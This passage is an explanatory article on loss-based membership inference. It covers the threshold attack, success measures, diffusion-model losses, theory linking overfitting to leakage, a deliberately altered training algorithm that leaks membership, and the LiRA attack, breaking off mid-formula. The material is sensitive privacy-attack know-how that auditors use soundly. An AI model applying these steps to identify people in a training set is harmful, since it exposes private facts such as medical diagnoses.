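# Overfitting and loss-based membership inference: why longer-trained models are more exposed, and what the Carlini et al. results on diffusion models imply

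## What is loss-based membership inference, and how is its success measured?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular example, such as a photograph or a medical record, was in a machine learning model's training data. Loss-based membership inference uses only the model's loss on the example, a number that measures how badly the model does on it. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so an unusually low loss is a hint that the example was one of them.

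Membership in a training set can be sensitive in itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the attack for machine learning models, gives the example of a model trained on the clinical records of people with a certain disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set also learns the diagnosis.

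Privacy auditors run the same attacks to find out how much a model leaks. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) addresses AI models and personal data in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), and slides from the EDPB (2025) list resistance to membership inference among the things to test when a developer claims that a model is anonymous. Rights holders can use the attacks as evidence that a developer trained on their work. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, argue that such evidence is insufficient on its own, partly because a developer can paraphrase texts before training on them. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model. *Near-Duplicate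 Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) rejects a high score as proof of an individual copyright claim because the score may reflect training on a near-copy of the work. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns that a negative result does not prove that an example was absent from training.

### Training, loss and overfitting

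A model learns from a collection of examples called the training set. The training program feeds these examples to the model in small batches and, after each batch, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss. For a classifier, which assigns labels to inputs, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and 0.5 gives about 0.69. For a language model, the loss is this quantity averaged over the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text.

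An epoch is one pass over the whole training set, so after ten epochs the model has been trained on each example ten times, provided the set has no duplicates. Developers usually save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which let a researcher attack the same model at several points in training. For example, in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran a stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 updates.

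A model that has learned something general should do about as well on new examples as on the ones in its training set. Often it does worse. The generalisation gap measures the shortfall:

generalisation gap = average loss on unseen examples − average loss on training examples

Both averages are taken over examples from the same distribution, and a model is overfitted when the gap between them is large. This definition follows Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), whose paper *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* also proves results relating the size of the gap to an attacker's success. Some gap remains even in carefully trained models. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, using several common techniques against overfitting. It labelled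 92% of unseen images correctly, but its accuracy on the training images was 8 percentage points higher.

### The membership game and the loss threshold attack

Researchers define success at membership inference through a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker. Yeom and colleagues' version works as follows.

1. The challenger draws a training set at random from some distribution and trains a model on it.
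2. The challenger flips a fair coin and keeps the result secret.
3. On heads, the challenger picks a random example from the training set. On tails, the challenger draws a fresh example from the same distribution.
4. The attacker receives the example and access to the model, and answers "member" or "non-member".
5. The attacker wins the round if the answer matches the coin.

The attacker may know the distribution and the size of the training set. Neither depends on the coin, so as Yeom and colleagues point out, the only way to do better than chance is through the model. This no longer holds if members and non-members come from different distributions. If all the members are older documents and all the non-members are newer ones, for example, an attacker can tell them apart by date without using the model. This kind of dataset shift has undermined a number of published tests on language models.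 Banaei and colleagues avoided it by matching 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then flipping a coin to decide which document in each pair went into training.

Strictly, the game requires training a new model for every round, which *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) describes as often impractical. Researchers generally train one or a few models instead and score the attacker on many members and non-members of each model's training set.

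The simplest attack in this game is the loss threshold attack, which later papers credit to Yeom and colleagues. The attacker computes the model's loss ℓ(x) on the example x and compares it with a chosen value τ:

"member" if ℓ(x) < τ, otherwise "non-member"

Shokri and colleagues trained a separate attack model to recognise members from the target model's outputs. Yeom and colleagues later found that their own attack did almost as well with much less computation. To choose the threshold τ, an attacker can start from the model's average error, if the developer has published it. Otherwise, the attacker can train reference models on known data to learn what losses to expect.

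The access an attacker needs depends on the kind of model. For a classifier, the attacker needs only the true label and the probability the model assigns to it, and many services return that probability with every query. For a language model, the attacker needs the token probabilities, either from published weights or from an interface that returns them. Image generators are harder to attack this way because someone who can only enter prompts and collect finished images cannot obtain a loss. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) therefore assumes "white-box" access for its loss-based attacks, meaning that the attacker can run the network itself on any image.

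### Measures of success

Any threshold produces a true positive rate (TPR), the share of members that the attacker correctly flags, and a false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. The table gives invented losses for two models, A and B, each with five members and five non-members.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on members | 0.05, 0.10, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.08, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60, 0.70 |
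| Losses on non-members | 0.30, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Generalisation gap | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| TPR at τ = 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| FPR at τ = 0.5 | 40% | 40% |
| Accuracy at τ = 0.5 | 60% | 60% |
| Membership advantage at τ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| AUC | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TPR at 0% FPR | 40% | 0% |

Membership advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which here is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect attack scores 1. When members and non-members are equally common, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one.

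AUC, the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR as the threshold varies, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random member gets a higher membership score than a random non-member, which for this attack means a lower loss. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For each model in the table, the member has the lower loss in 16 of the 25 possible member–non-member pairs, so the AUC is 16/25 = 0.64.

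The two models look equally exposed by all of these measures at τ = 0.5, but they are very different for an attacker who wants to be sure of an answer. On model A, a threshold of 0.2 catches two of the five members and no non-members. On model B, a non-member has the lowest loss, so every threshold that catches a member also wrongly flags a non-member. TPR at a fixed FPR captures this difference. The evaluator sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags only a chosen share of non-members, then reports the share of members it catches. Tuning the threshold for accuracy would have made model B look more exposed, since the best attainable accuracy is 70% on model A and 80% on model B.

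Carlini and colleagues make the same argument with a larger imaginary population. One attack identifies a known 0.1% of users without error and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any given user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first seriously harms anyone.

This problem occurred in practice with their CIFAR-10 classifier. The loss threshold attack reached 60% accuracy, but only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses were members, even though the attacker should be most confident about these images. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack identified no members. It was better at identifying non-members, since the 1% of images with the highest losses were all non-members. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training set, but an image may have a low loss only because it is easy to classify. LiRA, the likelihood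 ratio attack that Carlini and colleagues proposed in response, accounts for this by comparing an example's loss with its losses under reference models.

TPR at a low FPR has since become the usual measure, and a test can score poorly on it despite a fairly high AUC. Using the closest reference model available in their experiment, Banaei and colleagues obtained an AUC of 0.767 but a TPR of only 3.8% at 1% FPR. If an investigator applied such a test to 10,000 documents, of which 100 were members, it would correctly flag about 4 members and wrongly flag about 99 non-members, so about 96% of the documents it flagged would be non-members. An AUC well above 0.5 is therefore good evidence that membership leaves a trace in the model, but much weaker evidence that anyone could act on the result for a single document.

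### The loss of a diffusion model

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, starting from pure noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the form of training that most later work builds on. To process a training image x, the training program

1. picks a timestep t at random between 1 and 1,000;
2. draws random noise ε, one value for every number in the image;
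3. mixes the two into a noisy image, xₜ = √aₜ · x + √(1 − aₜ) · ε, where aₜ falls from almost 1 at the first timestep to almost 0 at the last;
4. gives the model xₜ and t, and has it predict ε;
5. measures the squared error of the prediction.

That squared error is the loss:

ℓ(x, t, ε) = ‖ε − f(xₜ, t)‖²

where f is the model. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the mixture at t = 100 is roughly 0.95 times the image plus 0.32 times the noise, and the picture is easy to recognise. At t = 500 the weights are about 0.28 and 0.96, and little of it remains.

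A classifier has one loss for each labelled image, but a diffusion model has a different loss for every combination of timestep and noise draw. As Nasr and colleagues observe, "the loss" of an image is therefore not well defined until the attacker has fixed both. An attacker can get a steadier measurement by choosing a timestep and averaging the loss over several noise draws. Training covers only some of these combinations, because it uses a single timestep and a single noise draw each time it processes an image. Over 100 epochs, it covers at most 100 of the 1,000 timesteps for that image, and the exact noise practically never recurs.

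### Fréchet Inception Distance

The loss of a diffusion model is a poor guide to how good its pictures look. Ho and colleagues got their best images from the simplified loss above, although a different version of the objective scored better as a measure of likelihood. Researchers therefore usually track image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. It compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. An existing image-recognition network, Inception, turns every image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features. The evaluator then computes the mean m and the covariance matrix C (how the features vary together) for each set, and combines them:

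FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same means and covariances score 0. Heusel and colleagues used 50,000 generated images for each measurement. Their best score on CIFAR-10 was 24.8, and three years later Ho and colleagues' diffusion model reached 3.17.

FID has known faults, although *AdvFD* (2026) still describes Fréchet distances as standard tools for evaluating image generators. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that FID does not strongly predict how often people mistake generated images for real ones. A more important fault for membership inference is that FID, by convention, compares generated images with the training set. Ho and colleagues' score of 3.17 was measured this way; the same model scored 5.24 against test images, though the smaller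 size of the test set may explain some of the difference. A generator that reproduced its training images would therefore score very well. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021), a report on a large competition for image generators, calls this well known and found that entries with better FID also tended to memorise more. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) accordingly treats FID as a secondary measure in its experiments on small training sets. When FID falls during training, the generated images may be getting better or getting closer to the training images, and FID alone cannot distinguish between the two.

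## Why does overfitting expose the training set?

Every training step lowers the loss on the examples it uses. Part of the improvement carries over to unseen examples because the model has learned something that applies to them too, and the rest benefits only the training examples. As the improvement limited to training examples accumulates, the gap between the losses of members (training examples) and non-members widens, and an attacker who can compute losses can begin to separate the two groups. This explanation goes back to Shokri and colleagues, who measured the connection between overfitting and membership inference, and to Yeom and colleagues, who proved it for some simple attacks.

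### What a training step does to the two losses

The gradient of the loss on an example lists how fast that loss rises as each parameter of the model increases. A training step moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Suppose a step of size η uses one example, whose gradient is g₁, and let g₂ be the gradient for some other example. For small η,

change in the loss on the example used ≈ −η g₁·g₁

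change in the loss on the other example ≈ −η g₁·g₂

The product g₁·g₁ is a sum of squares, so the loss on the example used falls unless its gradient is zero. The loss on the other example falls only if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction.

Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured how much a training step on one image improves the loss on others. They trained networks on standard image collections and compared the gradients of pairs of images at various stages of training. Early on, a step on one image usually lowered the loss on other images of the same class. Once overfitting began, the overlap between gradients fell towards zero, even within a class. A step on one image then no longer consistently helped any other image, so further training mostly lowered the losses of members.

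The same reasoning works for a whole training set. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Why Neural Networks Generalize Well Through GSNR of Parameters*, consider steps that use all n training examples at once. Let g be the average gradient over the training set and g′ the average over an equally large set of unseen examples. One step lowers the training loss by about η g·g and the loss on unseen examples by about η g·g′. Both averages estimate the same underlying gradient m, each with its own sampling error: g = m + e and g′ = m + e′. The errors average to zero and are independent of each other. On average, then, g·g equals m·m plus the mean of e·e, while g·g′ equals only m·m. The difference is the growth of the generalisation gap:

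expected growth of the gap per step ≈ η V / n

Here V is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all parameters. The accidental features of the training sample, e, influence the direction of the step and also appear in the training loss, so following them lowers that loss. They are unrelated to those of the unseen sample. The gap therefore tends to grow with every step, and it grows a quarter as fast with four times as much data.

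The derivation assumes a small step size and that g and g′ follow the same distribution, which is exactly true only at the start, before the parameters depend on the training set. Liu and colleagues tested it on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using training sets of 1,000 to 15,000 images, networks of several widths and varying shares of random labels. They compared the predicted and measured ratios of improvement on unseen images to improvement on training images. The two agreed closely early in training. By epoch 2,500 the agreement was looser, although the correlation remained high. The formula therefore explains well why the gap opens, but it cannot give the size of the gap after long training. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) extends the derivation to training methods that scale the step separately for each parameter.

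For linear regression, which has an exact solution, the end result is known as well. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, start from a classical identity:

error on a training example = (1 − h) × error on it if it had been left out

The leverage h lies between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the example pulls the fitted model towards itself. The leverages in a training set add up to the number of fitted parameters. With 10 parameters and 100 examples, the average leverage is 0.1, and an example with that leverage has 0.9² = 81% of the squared error it would have as a non-member. With 50 parameters, the average leverage is 0.5 and the squared error falls to 0.5² = 25% of its non-member value.

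The gap for an individual example can differ greatly from the average. For normally distributed data, Dorseuil and colleagues show that an example's expected gap is roughly proportional to how unusual its inputs are, multiplied by the square of its distance from the true relationship. Examples that are both unusual and hard to predict are therefore the most exposed. Each example's gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n as the training set grows.

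### From the gap to a success rate

Yeom and colleagues' Theorem 2 converts the generalisation gap into an attacker's membership advantage. It assumes the membership game described above, in which members and non-members come from the same distribution, and a loss between 0 and some known limit B. It makes no other assumptions about the model or how its losses are distributed.

The attacker computes the loss ℓ on the example, answers "non-member" with probability ℓ/B, and otherwise answers "member". If B is 1 and the loss is 0.3, the attacker says "non-member" 30% of the time. Averaging over all non-members, the probability of the answer "non-member" is their average loss divided by B. The same holds for members with their own average loss. So

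true positive rate = 1 − (average loss on training examples) / B

false positive rate = 1 − (average loss on unseen examples) / B

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

**membership advantage = generalisation gap / B**

Suppose a classifier labels 100% of its training examples and 80% of unseen examples correctly. Let the loss be 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, so that B = 1. The average loss is then 0 on training examples and 0.20 on unseen examples, and the attacker's advantage equals the gap, 0.20. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the attacker guesses correctly (1 + 0.20)/2 = 60% of the time.

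With this loss, the attack is deterministic. The attacker says "member" whenever the classifier is right, which catches every member but also wrongly flags 80% of non-members.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) checked this on real data in *White-box vs Black-box*. They trained simple classifiers to tell trucks from boats, using between 400 and 6,000 images. With 400 images, accuracy was 97.9% on the training images and 93.8% on unseen ones. With that gap of 4.1 points, the attack should guess membership correctly 52.05% of the time, and they measured 52.1%. With 6,000 images, the gap was 1.5 points and the attack was right 50.7% of the time.

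The theorem also applies to the loss threshold attack. Answering "non-member" with probability ℓ/B is the same as drawing a threshold uniformly at random between 0 and B and answering "non-member" if the loss is at or above it. So the gap divided by B is the average advantage over all thresholds in that range, and the best threshold does at least as well as this average.

A loss-based attack can do much better than the gap guarantees. In the invented example of models A and B above, taking 1 as the upper limit of the loss, the gaps guarantee advantages of 0.17 for model A and 0.11 for model B, but the best thresholds reach 0.4 and 0.6. Model B has the smaller gap but is easier to attack by this measure, so comparing two models' gaps does not reliably show which one is more exposed. A gap of zero does not prove that a model is safe, either. Yeom and colleagues construct a model that leaks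 membership with almost no overfitting.

The theorem also requires a bounded loss, but developers often use losses that have no upper bound. The negative logarithm of a probability grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, and the squared error of a diffusion model has no fixed upper bound either. An attacker can cap such a loss at some value B, but the theorem then applies only to the gap in the capped loss, which may be smaller than the gap in the original loss.

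### Gaussian errors

Theorem 3 covers one case with an unbounded loss. The model predicts a number, such as the right dose of a drug, and its error is the true value minus the prediction. Yeom and colleagues assume that

- errors on training examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_S;
- errors on unseen examples follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a larger standard deviation σ_D;
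- the attacker knows both standard deviations.

The attacker answers "member" if the observed error is more likely under the training distribution. Because that distribution is narrower, this means answering "member" whenever the error is close enough to zero, which is again a threshold on the loss. The two bell curves cross at a distance from zero of

σ_D √(2 ln r / (r² − 1)), where r = σ_D / σ_S

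and the share of each distribution inside that distance gives the true and false positive rates. With erf, the standard error function for normal distributions, the result is

**membership advantage = erf(r·k) − erf(k), where k = √(ln r / (r² − 1))**

Only the ratio r matters. The table gives the results for four values, with equal numbers of members and non-members in the last column.

| Ratio r of unseen to training error spread | TPR | FPR | Membership advantage | Correct guesses |
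|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71% | 66% | 0.05 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 58% | 0.19 | 60% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% | 0.32 | 66% |
| 5 | 93% | 29% | 0.65 | 82% |

At a ratio of 1.1, the average squared error is 21% higher on unseen examples than on training examples, and the attacker has very little advantage. At a ratio of 2, the squared error is four times as high, but the attacker still flags half of all non-members as members. The advantage approaches 1 only as the ratio grows without limit.

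Developers often publish a single error figure, so the attacker may know σ_S but not σ_D. In that case, Yeom and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at σ_S. Under the same assumptions, this lowers the attacker's advantage only slightly, from 0.32 to 0.30 at a ratio of 2.

### The first measurements

Shokri and colleagues had already compared attack success with overfitting on models trained by a Google service, whose training process they did not control. For each model, they recorded the accuracy on training and unseen records, and the precision of their attack, which is the share of records flagged as members that really were members. Guessing gives a precision of 0.5 because they tested equal numbers of members and non-members. The last column below, calculated from the two accuracies, gives the precision of a much simpler rule that calls a record a member whenever the model labels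 it correctly.

| Data (number of classes for purchases) | Training accuracy | Accuracy on unseen records | Difference | Attack precision | Precision of the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.006 | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| Purchases (2) | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.015 | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| MNIST | 0.984 | 0.928 | 0.056 | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Purchases (10) | 0.999 | 0.866 | 0.133 | 0.550 | 0.536 |
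| Texas hospital stays | 0.668 | 0.517 | 0.151 | 0.657 | 0.564 |
| Purchases (20) | 1.000 | 0.781 | 0.219 | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Purchases (50) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Locations | 1.000 | 0.673 | 0.327 | 0.678 | 0.598 |
| Purchases (100) | 0.999 | 0.659 | 0.340 | 0.935 | 0.603 |

The attack barely worked on the three models with the smallest differences and worked best on the model with the largest. It also did far better than the simple rule when the model was badly overfitted, because the model's probabilities contained more information than whether its label was right.

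The table cannot isolate the effect of overfitting, however. The purchase models differ in their number of classes as well as in the gap between their training and test accuracy, and Shokri and colleagues argue that having more classes itself leaks information. The location model had a slightly larger gap than the 50-class purchase model, but the attack was much less precise on it. Comparing individual classes within models helps somewhat, since Shokri and colleagues found that classes with a larger gap tended to have higher attack precision.

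Shokri and colleagues also used an Amazon service to train two models on the 100-class purchase data. One model made at most 10 passes over the data, and the other made at most 100 with stronger regularisation (a penalty that discourages overfitting). The gap between training and test accuracy was 47 points with 10 passes and 50 points with 100, and the attack's median precision across classes rose from 0.74 to 0.84. This is an early hint that longer training increases exposure, although the regularisation changed too. Google's model leaked more than both Amazon models, despite a smaller gap of 34 points. They concluded that a more overfitted model leaks more, "but only for models of the same type".

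Yeom and colleagues then tested their theory on models whose overfitting they could adjust. They did this through regularisation and the structure of the model, and did not use the length of training. For linear regression and decision trees they used three datasets:

- gene activity in the eye tissue of 120 rats;
- the records of 4,819 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner, with the weekly dose as the number to predict;
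- the ratings that 2,416 Netflix users gave one film, predicted from which other films they had rated.

The experiments used 100 random divisions of the data, each with three quarters for training. When the attacker knew the spread of errors on both training and unseen examples, the measured advantage agreed with Theorem 3. When the attacker knew only the training spread, the attack did better than predicted because the errors were not normally distributed. Far more training errors lay very close to zero than a normal distribution would produce, so a tighter threshold often worked better. In one overfitted regression model, the spread was 0.28 on training examples and 0.89 on unseen ones, a ratio of about 3.2.

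For image classifiers, they tested eight widths of a convolutional network, from 1 to 128 filters in the first layers. They used 17,500 images from MNIST and 15,000 each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training on half of each set and testing on the other half. The attacker used the average training loss as the threshold. The results followed the curve from Theorem 3 less closely than the regression results did, as expected for a loss that cannot be negative and is not Gaussian. With a network as wide as the one Shokri and colleagues used, precision was 0.505 on MNIST, 0.694 on CIFAR-10 and 0.874 on CIFAR-100, and the attack identified over 99% of members on all three. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 98%, 44% and 14% of non-members, in the same order.

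In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) followed individual classifiers through training, which neither earlier paper did, and ran several attacks every 10 epochs. Nearly all the attacks improved steadily as training went on, and their accuracy correlated strongly with the generalisation gap. Two of their other experiments are consistent with the account of gradient steps given above. When they replaced 10% of the labels in CIFAR-100 with wrong ones, which a model can fit only case by case, the accuracy of a confidence-based attack rose from 81.9% to 87.4%. When they fine-tuned a network pretrained on other images on CIFAR-100, the same attack reached only 58.2%, against 82.2% on a network trained from scratch. They attribute the difference to the smaller learning rates and gradients of fine-tuning.

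The gap between training and test performance is an imperfect predictor of vulnerability to stronger attacks. *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models* (2025) tested how well simple statistics predict the true positive rate of LiRA, and found that the accuracy gap was a better predictor than the loss gap. It recommends using the loss threshold attack's true negative rate, which is the share of non-members that the attack correctly identifies. This reliably predicted LiRA's true positive rate for models with accuracy gaps from almost zero to over 50 points.

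### When is the loss all an attacker needs?

Sablayrolles and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker who can examine a model's millions of parameters can infer membership no better than one who can only compute the loss on the example in question.

Their main assumption concerns the randomness of training. If the same training set can produce many different models, they suppose that the probability of ending with parameters θ is

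P(θ) ∝ exp(−(total loss of θ on the training set) / T)

The temperature T measures how random training is. At a low temperature, training almost always ends near the lowest possible loss. Another assumption is that each example entered the training set independently, with the same known probability.

Now compare two possibilities for an example x while keeping the rest of the training set fixed. If x was a member, the formula contains an extra factor exp(−ℓ(θ, x)/T). Everything else that depends on θ appears in both cases and cancels when the attacker divides one probability by the other. The logarithm of the ratio is

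(τ(x) − ℓ(θ, x)) / T

where τ(x) is a kind of average of the loss on x over models trained without it. The attacker also has to average over the possible contents of the rest of the training set, but θ still enters only through the loss on x.

Suppose members and non-members are equally common and τ(x) is known. A loss equal to τ(x) then means a 50% probability of membership. If the temperature T is 0.2, a loss 0.2 below τ(x) raises the probability to 73%, and a loss 0.2 above lowers it to 27%. At a higher temperature, the same difference in loss is weaker evidence. Randomness in training therefore protects members, and differential privacy relies on the same principle.

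The quantity τ(x) corrects for each example's difficulty, as LiRA does, and attackers can estimate it with reference models. If they instead assume that τ is the same for every example, the optimal rule becomes the loss threshold attack. Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, shows that the generalisation gap then reappears. Subtracting the average score of non-members from that of members cancels the constant τ and leaves a quantity proportional to the difference between their average losses.

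Sablayrolles and colleagues found little benefit from individual thresholds on CIFAR-10, where they gave 77.6% accuracy, compared with 77.1% for a single threshold. Accuracy misses much of their value, though, because they matter most at low false positive rates. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, a single threshold reached 90.4% accuracy against a large network trained for 90 epochs on half the images. Training on randomly flipped and cropped copies narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, and the attack's accuracy fell to 68.0%.

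Later authors have relied on the optimality result to justify studying only attacks that use a model's outputs. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion under similar assumptions, and *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) still cites the result as a reason not to consider attacks that use the parameters.

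However, the assumption about randomness does not fit ordinary training. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, point out that it describes a special procedure in which the developer adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks the step size towards zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches, takes substantial steps and stops after a finite number. Suri and colleagues derive a different distribution for it, in which the probability of a set of parameters also depends on the gradient and on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The best attack therefore needs access to the parameters. They built such an attack, and it outperformed earlier ones in simple settings.

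Their own derivation assumes that training has settled near a minimum around which the loss is roughly quadratic, and that removing one example leaves the curvature and the minimum loss almost unchanged. Their formula still includes the loss on the example, alongside the new terms, so the loss is still evidence about membership. But an auditor who finds that a loss-based attack fails cannot conclude that every attack would fail.

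## Can a model leak membership without overfitting?

Overfitting is enough to make a model leak membership, because any generalisation gap in a bounded loss gives an attacker some advantage, but it isn't necessary. A model with almost no gap can still reveal some of its members, either because someone tampered with its training or because it has memorised a few unusual examples. The gap is an average over the whole training set, so those few examples hardly change it.

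### A training algorithm designed to leak

Yeom and colleagues proved that a small gap does not rule out leakage. Their Theorem 4 shows that any training algorithm with a small gap and a bounded loss can be deliberately altered so that its models have nearly the same gap, but an attacker who knows which inputs to use can determine membership almost perfectly.

The altered algorithm and the attacker share a key, which defines two functions that look random. F maps each input to another input, and G maps each input to a label.

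1. For every training input x, the altered model answers G(x) when it receives F(x). On all other inputs it behaves like the original model.
2. To test an example, the attacker computes F(x), enters it into the model and checks whether the answer is G(x).
3. The attacker repeats the test with k different keys and answers "member" only if every answer matches.

Members always pass. A non-member passes only by luck, which with ten possible labels and three keys happens about once in 1,000 tests. If c is the number of possible labels and μ is the tiny probability that a fresh example is already in the training set, then

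membership advantage = 1 − μ − 1/cᵏ

The alteration barely affects the gap because the coded inputs are such a small share of all possible inputs that a test set practically never contains one.

Yeom and colleagues also tried a simpler version on real networks. For each real training image, they added three coded images with their arbitrary labels, then trained an ordinary convolutional network on the enlarged set. This lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 4.7 on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 on CIFAR-100. Once the networks had at least 16 filters in their first layers, the attacker's membership advantage was 0.9 or more on all three datasets. The gap between training and test accuracy in the larger networks was under 2 points on MNIST and at least 80 on CIFAR-100, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

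Of these, only MNIST gives a real example of leakage without overfitting, since the CIFAR networks were badly overfitted. Even the MNIST networks had memorised an arbitrary label for every coded image, but the gap does not measure performance on coded images. Yeom and colleagues present the scheme as a threat from a malicious software library or cloud service. The theorem establishes that a small gap cannot guarantee privacy, but it does not show how often honest training produces a leaky model with a small gap.

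### A few memorised examples

Honest training can leak for a more ordinary reason. Suppose a model memorises 1% of its members outright and treats the other 99% exactly as it treats non-members. Suppose also that the attacker has a score that ranks the memorised examples above everything else. A random member then beats a random non-member for certain if it is memorised, and half the time otherwise:

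AUC = 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

At an FPR of 0.1%, the attacker catches all the memorised members and 0.1% of the rest:

TPR = 1% + 99% × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

The AUC is almost the same as guessing would achieve, but the TPR is eleven times what guessing would achieve. If members and non-members are equally common, about 92% of the examples the attacker flags are members.

The gap between training and test loss would be too small to reveal the leak. If the average loss on unseen examples is 0.25, and the memorised 1% of training examples have a loss of 0 instead of that average, the gap is only 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025. An AUC of 0.505 could equally come from a tiny shift in the scores of all members. With normally distributed scores, that shift would give a TPR of about 0.106% at 0.1% FPR, which is useless to an attacker.

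In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* (2018), Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for memorised examples of this kind in neural networks whose training and test accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. They used the Adult census records, the MNIST digits and a small set of breast tumour measurements. For each dataset they trained 100 target models, with every record in the training sets of exactly 50.

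Their attack first selects records that are unlikely to have a close neighbour in the training set, using the outputs of a set of reference models to represent each record. A record with near-copies is a poor target because the model may behave the same way whether or not it trained on that record. For each selected record, the attacker collects the losses of reference models trained without it. If the target model's loss on the record is lower than almost all of these, the attacker infers that the record was in the training set.

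The table gives the results when the attacker required a loss in the lowest 1% of the estimated distribution. The false positive rates are calculated from the counts.

| Data | Records attacked | Correct flags | False flags | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 13 of 20,000 | 34 | 12 | 5.2% | 1.8% | 74% |
| Tumours | 5 of 200 | 8 | 1 | 3.2% | 0.4% | 89% |
| MNIST | 16 of 20,000 | 591 | 42 | 73.9% | 5.3% | 93% |

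The MNIST evidence is by far the strongest. With a stricter threshold, the attack still detected the 16 images in 195 of 800 possible cases, with no false positives. The tumour result is based on nine flags, and a quarter of the flags on Adult were wrong.

Long and colleagues judged generalisation by accuracy, but a network can label members and non-members equally well and still assign much higher probability to the correct labels for members. The gap in loss may therefore have been larger than the gap in accuracy suggests.

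They also varied the length of training on MNIST. Training for 10,000 epochs instead of 1,000 raised test accuracy from 96% to 98%, but it also raised the attack's true positive rate on its chosen images from 6% to 74%. The two rates cover different selections, however, with 28 images in one case and 16 in the other. A penalty on large parameters, a standard measure against overfitting, reduced the number of vulnerable images from 52 to 1. With the milder penalty, the attack still identified that image in over half of the models trained on it, without false alarms.

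In another experiment, the attacker never queried the models with the target record. For one person in the Adult data, the loss on the record itself did not reveal membership in any model. The attacker instead queried the models with 15 other records, chosen because training on the target affected the answers to them. Those answers revealed membership in 14% of the models trained on the target, again without a false alarm. A normal loss on an example therefore does not prove that training on it had no detectable effect.

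### How LiRA works

The worked example assumed a score that ranks memorised members above all non-members. The raw loss does not do this, because easy non-members also have low losses. LiRA, the attack Carlini and colleagues designed to correct for this, has five steps.

1. The attacker draws many training sets from the same distribution as the target's and trains a reference model on each. Half of the sets include the example x and half leave it out.
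2. For each reference model, the attacker records the probability p that it gives to the correct label of x, and converts it into the score φ = ln(p / (1 − p)).
3. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with x, and another to the scores from models trained without it.
4. The attacker computes the same score for the target model.
5. The attacker divides the height of the "with" curve at that score by the height of the "without" curve, and answers "member" if the ratio exceeds a threshold.

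In symbols, with N for the height of a normal curve,

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

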